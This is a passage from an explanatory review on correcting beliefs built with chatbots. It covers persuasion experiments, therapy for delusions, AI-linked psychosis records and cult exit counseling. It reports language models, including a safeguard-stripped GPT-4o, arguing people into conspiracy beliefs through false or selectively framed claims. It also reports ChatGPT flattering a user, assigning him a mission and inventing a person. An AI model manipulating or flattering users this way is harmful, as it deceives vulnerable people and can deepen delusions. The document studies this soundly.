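In the experiments so far, participants brought beliefs from elsewhere. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI strengthen a belief and then corrected it, which is probably the closest experimental test of correcting a co-built belief. They ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which they had to rate between 25 and 75 to take part. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes.

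The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by nearly 14 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by about 12 when the model argued against it. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99. In the second study, standard GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions.

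Everyone whom the AI had argued into greater belief then went through a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to the AI that had misled them, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterward, average belief was lower than before the persuasion began, by 5.8 points in the first study and 3.2 points in the second.

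So people can accept an argument against a belief that an AI has just talked them into. But the correction combined undercutting evidence, a notice that the AI might have invented things, with rebutting evidence in the conversation that followed. Participants rated their belief again only after both, so it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough. Perhaps the notice left much of the new belief in place, as the debriefing did in Anderson and colleagues' firefighter experiment, and the rebuttal removed the rest.

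When the AI argued against the theory from the start, participants' belief in it ended up about 12 points below its original level, roughly twice the drop among those who went through persuasion and then correction. One explanation is that some of the persuasion's effect remained after the correction. Another is that the correcting AI only had to answer false claims, not make the full case against the theory.

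The narrower task could be a serious weakness if the first AI had told no lies. In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It sometimes argued against the theory despite being instructed to argue for it, and it became less persuasive even when it argued in favor. But it still raised belief, mostly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much like the truthful flatterer in Chandra's simulation. A person who checks such a conversation line by line for false statements may find very few, so they would have to notice what the AI had left out.

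In the fourth study, newer models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored that instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

### From minutes to weeks

None of these studies included anyone who had built a belief with a chatbot over weeks. In the first study of induced beliefs, the chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation and the participant wrote about 120. Brooks worked on his theory for three weeks and acted on it. If people hold a belief more firmly after explaining it and acting on it, a five-minute chat reproduces very little of what happened to him.

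Starting confidence is hard to compare across these studies. The people in the induced-belief studies were unsure by design. Participants in *Just the Facts* were much surer, and even those in the top fifth for initial belief shifted as much as others. But someone can rate their confidence in a theory at 95 and think about it only twice a year. The rating does not measure how many other beliefs depend on the theory, or what the person would lose by giving it up. The importance question is a better guide, and answers to it suggest a smaller effect among the most committed.

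The participants were also paid survey-takers. The researchers who ran the 2024 experiments note that nobody knows whether a dialogue would change the minds of people who are active in conspiracy groups. People in the middle of a manic episode, as Irwin was, are probably rare in such samples. Even though participants were paid, 32 people in the Trump experiment left the debunking conversation early, compared with three who left the unrelated chat and none who left the list of facts. About twice as many people had been assigned to the debunking conversation as to either alternative, which explains only a small part of the difference. The average effect held when the researchers counted the people who left as unchanged, but a relative whose listener walked away would have lost the chance to make the argument.

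The biggest difference is that none of the experiments gave participants a chatbot afterwards that knew their theory in detail, praised them for it, and would answer the debunking argument point by point. Participants in the 2024 experiments went back to their ordinary lives for two months, where they could look up their theory and talk to others who believed it. In the induced-belief studies, the AI that had persuaded participants could not reply to the debunking.

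In the earlier example of the sister and the chatbot, only the rebuttals made the person surer of the belief. Debunking experiments measure confidence after an objection, but they mostly don't include a rebuttal.

These experiments do suggest that a good argument would be harder for the chatbot to cancel than the sister's arguments were. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the standard dialogue lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9. If one person's confidence fell by that amount and the ratings were true probabilities, their odds would have gone from about 4.1 to 1 down to 1.9 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 0.47 for the conversation. If the person then took the argument to their chatbot and gave its rebuttal a ratio of 1.5, as before, their confidence would rise to about 74%, still below where it started. The rebuttal would need a ratio above 2.1 to leave them more confident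 than they were at first, compared with 1.19 in the sister's case.

By this reasoning, an objection the person fully expected is riskier than a specific argument they have not heard before. But these figures come from applying the average result for public conspiracy theories to one imaginary believer. Someone used to accepting everything the chatbot generates may well give its answer a ratio above 2.1.

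### An experiment with a chatbot to go back to

To find out, researchers could have people build a harmless false belief with a chatbot over two weeks, then let some of them return to the chatbot after a correction. The belief might concern an online game with hidden rules, such as what makes the plants in an imaginary garden grow. Each participant would spend half an hour a day developing a theory with the chatbot, which the researchers would have instructed to agree and elaborate. As in the induced-belief studies, participants would learn before they consented that some of the information might be inaccurate.

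The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four conversations. In the first, someone argues against the theory with facts about the game. In the second, they explain that the chatbot agrees with everybody, without discussing the theory. In the third, re-anchoring, they help the participant plan a test and run it in the game without the chatbot. The fourth is about something else. Afterwards, half of each group would go back to the chatbot for a week and the other half would lose access to it.

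Everyone would answer several questions about their confidence right after the conversation and again a week later. The researchers would then show them new evidence against the theory to measure their resistance to it.

The important comparison is between two groups that go back to the chatbot, one after hearing the argument and one after the unrelated conversation. If the argument group ends the week surer of their theory than the other group, or responds less to the new evidence, then arguing has entrenched the belief. If the two groups end up level, the chatbot has only undone the argument's effect. If the group that ran its own test keeps its gains while the argument group loses them, re-anchoring has an advantage that a single-session experiment could not detect.

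This would be expensive because it would need many participants. *Just the Facts* calculated, when planning the second wave of its first experiment, that it needed about 150 people in each altered version and 350 in the standard one to have a good chance of detecting a halved effect. Eight groups of 150 would require 1,200 people, each taking part for three weeks. Rani and colleagues lost 28 of their 105 recruits over a month, and at that rate the study would have to start with more than 1,600.

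Few people would risk their savings or their marriage over the rules of an imaginary garden, so a second study would need volunteers who already hold a belief they built with a chatbot, with clinicians on hand. The researchers could not ethically send half of them back to the chatbot. Many would probably go back anyway, and with their permission, the researchers could read the chat logs to see how the chatbot answered the argument.

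## Confronting clinical delusions compared with testing them together

Probably few of the volunteers in the debunking experiments had clinical delusions. Therapists who treat delusions now mostly examine the evidence with patients and help them test their beliefs, a form of re-anchoring, rather than telling them they are wrong. Trials show that this helps somewhat. There is much less evidence that confrontation does harm, and most of it comes from one very small study.

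### Whether delusions can respond to evidence

To identify a delusion, psychiatrists look at how a person responds to evidence as well as what he believes, because the belief alone is not enough. A man who is certain that his wife is having an affair may be right, simply mistaken, or deluded. The diagnostic manual's definition therefore depends on whether the belief is fixed. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) describes a patient who said that his own hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked if he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so a doctor with three arms must have three hands.

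Arguing about a delusion or testing it can only help if the person can respond to evidence. Flores, a philosopher, thinks that people with delusions have this capacity, but that strange experiences, strong motives and reasoning biases usually prevent them from using it, much as an injury can keep a fast runner from running fast. One woman believed that she was dead. When examiners asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she said that her grandmother had her eyes closed and wasn't moving. The woman admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone, though it may already have been fading.

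Repeated measurements also suggest that delusions are less fixed than the definition implies. In *The measurement and modification of delusional behaviour*, Chadwick (1989) describes a study that followed nine patients for up to six months. At 69% of the weekly interviews, patients got the lowest score for adjusting their belief to recent events. But at some point each of the nine reported something that had made them doubt or give up the belief. An article in Psychiatric Times suggests that most patients with delusions may have at least one reason for doubt before any therapist encourages them to doubt.

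### Two early studies

In 1973 Watts, Powell and Austin warned that attacking a delusion too directly could provoke reactance and strengthen it. They proposed that therapists start with the beliefs a patient holds least strongly and question the evidence instead of the belief. The therapist would ask the patient to consider another explanation without having to adopt it, and would encourage the patient to voice the arguments against the belief.

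They tried this on three men with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. One thought strangers could see he looked odd and provoked him on purpose. His conviction fell, but he was also gradually returning to places he had avoided. The other two believed they looked feminine. Each had six sessions of relaxation, then six of discussion, then practice in social situations. On a scale from 0 to 4, one man's average conviction was 2.4 at the start, 2.6 after relaxation and 1.9 after the discussions. The other man's average went from 1.4 to 1.6 and then to 0.9.

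Chadwick points out that these falls could have been a delayed effect of the relaxation, because both men had the treatments in the same order. The researchers also did not confront anyone, so their results can't show that confrontation would have been worse.

Milton, Patwa and Hafner compared the two methods in 1978. They recruited 16 patients who had held delusions for at least five years and randomly assigned them to confrontation or to the gentler method, which they called belief modification. Each patient had five weekly sessions. In the confrontation group, therapists began with the most strongly held beliefs and kept denying them, politely but firmly. They also told patients that they must be mistaken or they wouldn't be in hospital. In the modification group, therapists followed the 1973 guidelines and avoided disagreeing where they could.

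Seven patients in each group completed all the measures. After five sessions, average conviction had fallen slightly in both groups, by amounts that could have been due to chance. Six weeks later it had fallen further in the modification group, and significantly more than in the confrontation group. At the end of treatment, four of the seven patients in the confrontation group were more convinced than at the start, compared with none in the modification group.

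Those four patients are the most direct evidence that confronting a delusion can entrench it. Their group's average conviction did not rise, so the result was not a backfire effect. Confrontation may not have entrenched the four patients' delusions either. If four of the 14 patients were going to become more convinced whatever the therapist did, all four would end up in the same group by chance about 7% of the time. Conviction also fluctuates without any challenge. Chadwick describes a patient who went from rating two of his delusions definitely true to rating them definitely false within ten weeks, apparently helped by an increase in his medication.

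The confrontation also combined several things that might have caused resistance. Telling someone that being in hospital proves them wrong is an attack on their state of mind, like the one Brooks's brother made, and offers no facts about the belief. A therapist who calmly presented specific evidence might have had a different result. Confrontation also did not seem harmful in every respect, since social anxiety fell significantly in that group.

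Some psychiatrists continued to see a use for confrontation. *Delusions: when to confront the facts of life* (1982) argues that confrontation may have an important role because patients are often less certain of their delusions than psychiatrists had believed. The article suggests that the value of confrontation depends on the diagnosis, how convinced the patient is, how far the delusion has developed, and how understandable it is given the patient's life. Brooks was three weeks into his belief and full of doubts, so he might have been a good candidate.

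### How therapists examine a delusion

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) aims to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. It is now the standard psychotherapy for schizophrenia and related disorders, according to *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024).

Therapy begins with engagement, which means getting the patient to want to talk. In *Cognitive therapy for delusions in schizophrenia*, Cather, Penn and colleagues (2021) then develop a formulation, which explains what may be keeping the belief going. The preparation can take months. In *Delusional Phenomenology* (Sharp, Fear and colleagues, 1996), therapists held one or two interviews to build rapport and agree on which belief to discuss. They then spent five to eight sessions asking how the belief had begun and what had supported it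 since, before they started to question it.

The therapist also asks how certain the patient is, from 0 to 100%. *Delusions* (2004), a short guide for psychiatrists, recommends that the therapist then suggest they examine the belief together, as a scientist or detective would. It warns that a patient who remains 100% certain over several visits probably won't respond to treatment.

The therapist and patient then discuss the evidence, starting with the belief the patient is least sure of. For Brooks, that might have been the idea that agents were standing in line at his son's school. A therapist could have asked what he had noticed about those people and who else they might be, without mentioning chronoarithmics.

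Chadwick describes how this went with a 22-year-old man who believed that a witch followed him everywhere. His therapist, Alford, encouraged him to think of other explanations for his evidence and write them in a log book between sessions. Before treatment, the man's certainty varied between 45% and 80%. It fell steadily during 15 days of treatment, and by the last session he had rejected the belief. Three months later he still thought he had imagined the witch, but he wondered whether the voices he heard came from people in another dimension.

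Finally, the therapist and patient may agree on a test for the patient to carry out. People with delusions often take precautions, which therapists call safety behaviors, that prevent them from finding out they are wrong. For example, a woman who never leaves home because she expects an attack can't discover that nobody would have attacked her. Her test might be a short walk to a shop.

Testing a delusion together can also fail to change it. In a 1979 study by Hole, Rush and Beck, a man who claimed to be telepathic agreed to identify a word that the interviewer was concentrating on. He got it wrong and blamed interference from the devil. If he expected such interference all along, a wrong answer was about as likely whether or not he was telepathic (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean makes such excuses harder to make afterwards, but they remain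 possible.

Only two of the eight patients in that study tested their beliefs on their own initiative, and both had already begun to doubt them. Testing may therefore work best on people who are already changing their minds, which would make it look more effective than it is.

Sharp and colleagues treated six men with delusional disorder, in which delusions occur without most of the other symptoms of schizophrenia. Three became less convinced of their delusions, and the other three did not respond. One man who responded believed that a good spirit had taken him over and that an evil spirit was persecuting him. His therapist questioned only the belief about the evil spirit, and only that belief weakened. This suggests that discussing the evidence weakened it, because friendly attention or a general recovery should have affected both beliefs.

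### Average effects in trials

Researchers often report the effect of a therapy as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Hedges' *g* is nearly the same. *A life more ordinary* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 for earlier forms of CBT on persecutory delusions. With an effect of 0.3, there is about a 58% chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the therapy would be doing better than one who hadn't.

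Other approaches have produced effects of roughly similar size, though the estimates are very uncertain. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* reviews a program that teaches patients about habits of thought such as jumping to conclusions. Three of five meta-analyses found significant effects on delusions, ranging from 0.38 to 0.64, but the review graded all of this evidence as weak. *Trauma-focused psychological interventions for psychosis* reports that therapies addressing past trauma had an average benefit of 0.44 over control groups. Results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit to considerable harm. *Brief psychological interventions for schizophrenia* covers five studies of delusions, in which brief treatments had small to medium effects.

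These averages don't show whether arguing with a delusion is worse than testing it, because most of the therapies include both. They also don't show how much patients benefit simply from regular time with someone who listens.

### Evidence of safety compared with company

*Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) tested a newer form of CBT against befriending. The researchers recruited 130 patients in England who had believed for at least three months that others meant to harm them, and who were at least 60% sure of it. They randomly assigned 64 to the Feeling Safe Programme and 66 to befriending, each planned as about 20 sessions over six months. The same nine psychologists delivered both, so neither group had better or kinder therapists.

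In befriending, the psychologist acted as a good friend would, listening, showing empathy, avoiding confrontation and mostly keeping to everyday topics. Patients could talk about their fears if they wanted to.

Patients in the Feeling Safe group chose from sets of sessions on sleep, worry, self-confidence, voices, reasoning and safety. In the safety sessions, they gave up their usual precautions and entered situations they feared, to learn whether they were safe enough. The aim was to build a new belief about safety. Of the 64 patients, 56 completed the safety sessions and only one completed the reasoning sessions.

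| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction after 6 months | 49% | 60% |
| Average conviction after 12 months | 50% | 59% |
| Patients below 50% conviction after 6 months | 32 of 63 | 22 of 63 |

Adjusted for differences at the start, conviction was 10.7 points lower in the Feeling Safe group at six months, with a plausible range of about 2 to 20 points. Chance could explain both the difference in how many patients fell below 50% conviction and the difference in average conviction at 12 months.

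Conviction also fell by 27 points in the befriending group, where nobody tried to change the belief. Companionship may account for much of this. But every patient also continued their usual care, which may have contributed, and some of the fall in both groups is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers admitted only people with high conviction. A third group receiving only usual care would have shown how much conviction fell without either treatment.

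Freeman and colleagues divided the 10.7-point effect on conviction by the variation in conviction at the start of the trial, which was small because everyone had to be at least 60% sure to take part. This gave a *d* of 0.86, which looks far larger than the effect of older CBT. Dividing by the variation after treatment gives about 0.34. That is still a respectable result, since the comparison was with befriending, which is harder to beat than usual care alone. In two earlier trials, CBT had done no better than befriending by the end of treatment.

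The trial only partly separates the effect of evidence from the effect of company. Feeling Safe patients spent about a third more time with their psychologist than the befriended patients did, and many also worked on sleep or worry. By the end they felt less vulnerable than the befriended patients and were more willing to say they might be mistaken. Freeman and colleagues' statistical analysis links most of the extra fall in conviction to these two changes. But admitting that one might be mistaken is nearly the same as being less convinced, so that change doesn't explain much. Patients' ratings of how safe they felt around other people, which the new evidence should have raised most directly, did not differ significantly between the groups.

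A frightened person also has a good reason to test a belief, because learning that it is false would be a relief. Someone who believes they have made a great discovery may have more to lose. Flores quotes Robert Chapman, who recovered from grandiose and paranoid delusions and wrote that he had been afraid to check his ideas because they gave his life direction. A person who feels this way about a co-built belief might refuse even a harmless test.

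### Psychosis and chatbots in one hospital's records

In October 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a study of patients whose psychosis involved AI. According to Lee (2026) in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, they searched 578,058 records for words related to AI, selected patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read the records themselves. They found 73 such patients among the 215,712 who had received mental health care since December 2022.

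The researchers linked the psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of the 73 patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no sign of having used it, and 17 used chatbots in everyday ways. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were having their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Lee puts the figure for everyday users at about 18%.

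The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, so for most of them it was only part of the problem. It had set off new symptoms in three. The study can't show that chatbots cause psychosis. It comes from a single medical center, used an unvalidated rating system, and probably missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more people were also using chatbots by then.

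Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. She suggests validating their experience so that they begin to rely on clinicians and family to make sense of it, and regularly asking how they use AI. A clinician could validate Brooks's experience without agreeing with his belief, for example by telling him that living with the fear of surveillance sounds exhausting. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin similarly warned in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that challenging a delusion directly can cause distrust, but that people should not endorse it either.

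No trial seems to have tested confrontation, belief modification or CBT on chatbot-related delusions, so this advice depends on clinical judgment and research with other patients, who may differ in important ways. Morrin and colleagues examined 17 reported chatbot cases and found signs of delusions but not of hallucinations or disordered thought. This pattern is closer to delusional disorder than to schizophrenia, and only four of the 130 patients in the Feeling Safe trial had a diagnosis of delusional disorder.

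### When someone needs medical care

For some people, seeing a doctor matters more than how others discuss the belief with them. Warning signs include hearing voices, speech that others can't follow, and sleeping very little for several nights without seeming tired, which can be a sign of mania. A person who stops eating or can no longer look after themselves also needs prompt care. Suicidal thoughts, threats, or plans to do something dangerous because of the belief call for emergency help. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 about thoughts of suicide.

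Even a perfect answer about physics would not have treated Jacob Irwin's manic episode. New delusions can also have a physical cause that discussing the belief would not reveal. One man in Sharp and colleagues' study first became suspicious of others while taking more than the recommended dose of an appetite suppressant. Delusions also occur with brain damage and dementia, so a medical examination is worthwhile even when chatbot use seems to explain the delusion.

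Good results from therapy are no reason to delay medical care. In the Feeling Safe trial, 96% of the patients had a prescription for antipsychotic medication, so the trial shows what therapy can add to medical treatment but not whether therapy alone would be enough.

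## Exit counseling for members of cults

People who join cults often have no psychiatric diagnosis, and they share their beliefs with a whole group. Relatives who argue with them may still fail to change their minds. Since the 1970s some families have hired specialists, who at first often abducted members and now rely on voluntary conversation. The word "cult" is contested. Many sociologists prefer "new religious movement", and Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, stresses how much these groups differ from one another.

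### From abduction to conversation

Ted Patrick coined the term *deprogramming* in 1971, after a group called the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew. Patrick decided that such groups "programmed" their members and that only force could undo it. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes what followed. Szimhart has a stake in this history, since by his own estimate he worked on more than 300 cases as a deprogrammer and exit counselor.

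Deprogrammers or parents would seize a member, or keep them in a house or motel room, and make them listen to criticism of the group. According to Giambalvo's *From Deprogramming to Thought Reform Consultation*, some burned pictures of the leader, hoping the shock would "snap" the member into thinking again. Others mostly talked. A researcher who studied one five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member found coercion only briefly at the start and was surprised by how rarely the deprogrammers confronted the person.

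Between 1975 and 1977, American judges often granted parents conservatorships, court orders that gave them temporary control over an adult child. A California appeals court overturned several of these orders in 1977, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Public sympathy for deprogramming grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. In a survey two months later, almost a third of respondents in Washington, DC, were willing to have cult members forced to rejoin their families. New York's legislature twice passed a conservatorship bill, but the governor vetoed it both times (Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues, *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants*, 1996).

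Meanwhile, members who had resisted deprogramming were suing. The best-known case began in 1991 with a failed attempt to deprogram a young man named Jason Scott. He won a civil suit that bankrupted the Cult Awareness Network, because one of its volunteers had given his mother the deprogrammer's name. Kent and Szimhart think the case almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America.

Critics also objected to deprogramming on ethical grounds. In *Deprogramming The New Exorcism*, an article from the late 1970s, Shupe and colleagues compared it to casting out demons. Others pointed out that deprogrammers used the same pressure and isolation they accused cults of using. Deprogrammers replied that they were giving people back their freedom of thought.

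Forced deprogramming could also backfire. According to Kent and Szimhart, members who escaped often returned to the group more committed than before. Many groups had taught their members to expect persecution, so an abduction seemed to confirm the prediction. Jern and colleagues' model of beliefs that predict opposition describes the same pattern. Voluntary counseling did not entirely avoid this problem. In 1983 the leader of The Way International, a religious group, warned his followers about it too, calling it "mental terrorism".

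These reports of stronger commitment are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured members' commitment before and after deprogramming. The people who went back may also have been the most committed to begin with. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, compared 50 current and former members, some of whom had returned to their group after deprogramming. Length of membership differed significantly between the categories of participants.

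### How an intervention works

Exit counseling starts when a parent or spouse contacts a counselor, who first finds out whether the group is harming the member. Giambalvo turns away families whose real complaint is, for example, that a son plans to marry someone of another race. One practitioner, writing for the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA, 2015), asks relatives how the member has coped with past losses, whether he can admit to being wrong, and whom he trusts.

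Some counselors then spend two or three days preparing the family. Relatives learn what the group teaches and how it influences people, and work on how to talk with the member. The counselors also watch how relatives behave under pressure, since someone who can't stay calm may not be suited to a major role in the meeting.

Next, the family has to get the member to attend. Some members agree in advance. Others hear about the meeting only shortly before the counselors arrive, though they can refuse to talk or leave at any time. Rick Ross, who had led the attempt to deprogram Jason Scott, said in a 2010 talk that a member will often stay out of respect for the family, but not for a stranger's sake. CultNews published the talk as *Schenzhen International Symposium on Cultic Studies 2010*.

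A cult member's consent to exit counseling can be weak. *Ethical Problems in Exit Counseling* (Alnor and Enroth, 1992) describes a woman who came home to visit her parents in 1984 and found a counselor waiting. Giambalvo and colleagues later wrote standards that make the member the counselor's main client as soon as the intervention begins and require the counselor to stop immediately if anyone prevents the member from leaving.

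The conversations usually take three or four days. The counselor presents the member's involvement as a problem for the whole family and asks the member to review some information with them. This may include books, videos, news reports and the group's internal documents, and often covers things the group did not tell recruits, such as facts about the leader. The counselor also explains *thought reform*, the practitioners' term for systematically manipulating people without their informed consent. Members are often defensive at first, but may later voice doubts they had suppressed and offer examples from their own experience.

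A former member of the same group often takes part in the counseling. They know the group's vocabulary, can answer questions about the leader, and show by example that leaving does not end in disaster.

The member then decides whether to stay or leave. Giambalvo describes the purpose of exit counseling as an informed choice. Someone who leaves will need long-term support, and Giambalvo thinks it may be unethical to intervene if nobody has arranged it.

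Kent and Szimhart mention an Australian case that the family later described in a book. Helen Larsen had joined a small American group called the Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. Under its leaders' influence, she changed her name to Xanthe, left her family and moved more than 2,000 miles away. In 1993 her husband hired Szimhart and another counselor, and she left the group after talking with them.

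### Where it differs from a family argument

Exit counselors can spend days going through evidence, so they clearly don't think evidence itself entrenches beliefs. But the member hears it under different conditions than in a direct debate. Most of it comes from people who have studied the group or belonged to it, while relatives mainly help keep the member in the room. The member has agreed to listen, even if reluctantly, and can end the conversation. By contrast, Jacob Irwin's parents and sister questioned his theory at a family dinner, where he had not agreed to a review and they had no documents to show him.

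Counselors also tend to discuss the group's methods more than its doctrine. Suppose a leader claims to receive messages from another planet. A relative might offer rebutting evidence, such as signs that the planet is uninhabitable, while an exit counselor might offer undercutting evidence by showing that the leader copied the messages from an old novel.

Some exit counselors do challenge doctrine. Some Christian counselors try to correct a group's reading of the Bible, and skeptical counselors test its claims by scientific standards. Alnor and Enroth even criticized fellow evangelicals for thinking it unethical to guide members toward correct doctrine. Exit counseling therefore includes several methods, and no study seems to have compared those that challenge beliefs with those that don't.

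### What happened to members

In 1982 the psychologist Michael Langone surveyed parents through a newspaper for people worried about cults, and he published the results in 1984. The 94 parents who replied reported 62 forced deprogrammings, which lasted 8.5 days on average. In 39 cases (63%) the member left the group. The other 23 members went back, though six of them later left on their own. Combining his results with other reports, Langone estimated that between a quarter and a third of forced deprogrammings end with the member returning to the group.

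The newspaper had roughly 1,500 parents of cult members among its readers, so most did not reply, and those who did may have had unusual experiences. Of the deprogrammings they reported, 16% had led to lawsuits, a rate Langone considered far too high to be typical. Only seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have, though their children might have disagreed.

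Many members leave without any help. Barker found that 90% of people who attended a Unification Church workshop never joined, and most of those who did join left within two years. In a later survey of 308 former members of various groups, reported in Langone's *Questionnaire Study Preliminary Report*, 60% had left on their own, 17% after exit counseling or a voluntary deprogramming, and 13% after an involuntary one. This survey can't show which method works best, because it left out everyone who stayed.

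Ordinary turnover doesn't fully explain the deprogrammers' results. If half of a group's members leave over two years at a steady rate, fewer than 1% leave in any one week, whereas 63% left after deprogrammings that lasted little more than a week. But Langone noted that some families may have intervened when the member was about to leave anyway. A successful deprogramming may also shorten someone's time in the group by only a year or so, and a failed one can alienate them from their parents. *Wounded Faith*, a guide to spiritual abuse, therefore advises families that their main role is often to make an eventual departure easier.

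The evidence for exit counseling is no better. Practitioners have estimated that they succeed in about three-quarters of cases, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned members to exit counseling or an alternative. Kent and Szimhart admit that researchers understand only vaguely what makes an intervention work.

People can also leave a group without having recovered from it. In *The cult withdrawal syndrome*, Lewis and Bromley (1987) asked 154 former members about seven symptoms, including nightmares, amnesia, violent outbursts and "floating" (slipping back into the group's state of mind).

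| How they left | People | At least one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 89 | 27% |
| Voluntary exit counseling | 29 | 76% |
| Involuntary deprogramming | 36 | 89% |

These figures raise the possibility that clinicians had blamed cults for distress that came partly from the way people left. But families may have intervened mainly when a member was already doing badly. People who leave on their own have often had time to get used to the idea of leaving. Counselors may also teach former members to notice symptoms and attribute them to the group. The difference between the two kinds of intervention could also be due to chance.

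An earlier survey of more than 400 former members, by the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, found nearly the opposite. Those who had been deprogrammed said they needed 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others. Nearly half of the respondents came from the Unification Church, so the results may not apply well to other groups. Neither survey measured whether an intervention had made anyone surer of the group's teachings.

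### The dispute over brainwashing

Deprogramming rested on the idea that cults brainwash their members until they can't choose to leave. Most sociologists reject this idea. Barker argued that mind control poorly explained membership of the Unification Church, because few workshop visitors joined and most who did soon left. She also noted that supporters of the theory relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed, and that these people condemn their old groups considerably more than those who left unaided.

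Others worried about the theory's uses. Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, objected that it treated converts as having no motives of their own, and proposed voluntary counseling that did not take sides on their beliefs. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, argued that talk of mind control let critics avoid the issue of religious freedom, because taking members away from a faith they had not chosen would not violate their freedom to choose. The theory was still popular with the public. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, reports a survey in which 43% of New York residents agreed that moving from organized religion to a cult requires brainwashing.

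Practitioners have since defended a weaker claim. Langone accepted that most members leave voluntarily but denied that this ruled out manipulation of the rest. Some sociologists have suggested that brainwashing better explains how groups keep members than how they recruit them, which would fit Barker's figures for recruits. Kent and Szimhart concede that there is no proof of a brainwashing formula but point to specific practices, such as recruiting through front organizations, gradually cutting members off from outsiders, and telling people that the sensations produced by hours of chanting come from God.

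Exit counseling could work even if the theory of mind control is false. Kent and Szimhart allow that its successes may come from ordinary attitude change, in which people learn something new and reconsider. But a counselor who tells someone that a group controlled their mind may be replacing one doubtful belief with another. It would be safer to describe what the group did and let the person judge how much it affected them.

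### How far a chatbot resembles a cult

The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that several members of the support group Brooks helps to run compare getting out of their own delusional spirals to leaving a cult. A man named David told 404 Media that discussing a friend's chatbot-inspired ideas with him "felt like I was talking to a cult member".

Cult membership and Brooks's experience with ChatGPT have a good deal in common. The New York Review of Books describes a young Unification Church member named Chris who learned "love-bombing", or showering possible recruits with flattery and smiles. He renounced his parents and recited a vow to win the world for the church's founder. ChatGPT also flattered Brooks, assigned him an urgent mission to warn governments, and gave him reasons to discount his brother's reaction.

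Unlike a cult, a chatbot has no leader whose past a counselor can expose, and no fellow members whom the person would lose by leaving. It can invent people, but they can't show up in person, as a cult's members can. Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, told CBS News that she went to a beach at sunset to meet Aven, a woman ChatGPT had made up, and nobody came.

Exit counseling also depends on getting the member away from the group for a few days. A chatbot user with a phone can ask the chatbot about the counselor's evidence during any break. An equivalent intervention would need the user to agree not to use the phone until the conversations were over.

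A counselor can use the same file on the Unification Church with many families, but chronoarithmics had only one believer. Evidence about a chatbot's methods is easier to reuse, since Moore and colleagues found flattery and claims of grand significance in many users' logs. But that evidence would not address the founding idea, which came from Brooks himself, whereas Chris had no part in writing his church's doctrine.

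The transcript is the biggest practical advantage that chatbot cases have over cult cases. Exit counselors have to reconstruct what a group told someone from memories and from documents the group may have tried to hide. A chatbot user can usually open the whole record, search for every time they asked whether the idea was real, and read the replies in order. They could then compare those replies with another user's, if that person agreed to share them. Futurism reports that Brooks's support group tries to help people who are still in a spiral, so former users could fill the role that former members have in exit counseling. As in exit counseling, the user would need to agree to all this, because a relative who secretly read the chats might confirm whatever the chatbot had written about the family.

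## Debate, relationships and work in deradicalization programs

Governments have run programs to change extremists' minds, usually in prisons and on a much larger scale than exit counselors' work with cult members. Some programs relied almost entirely on debate, while others taught trades, found people jobs and paid for their weddings. If argument usually entrenched beliefs, the programs built on debate should have done worst.

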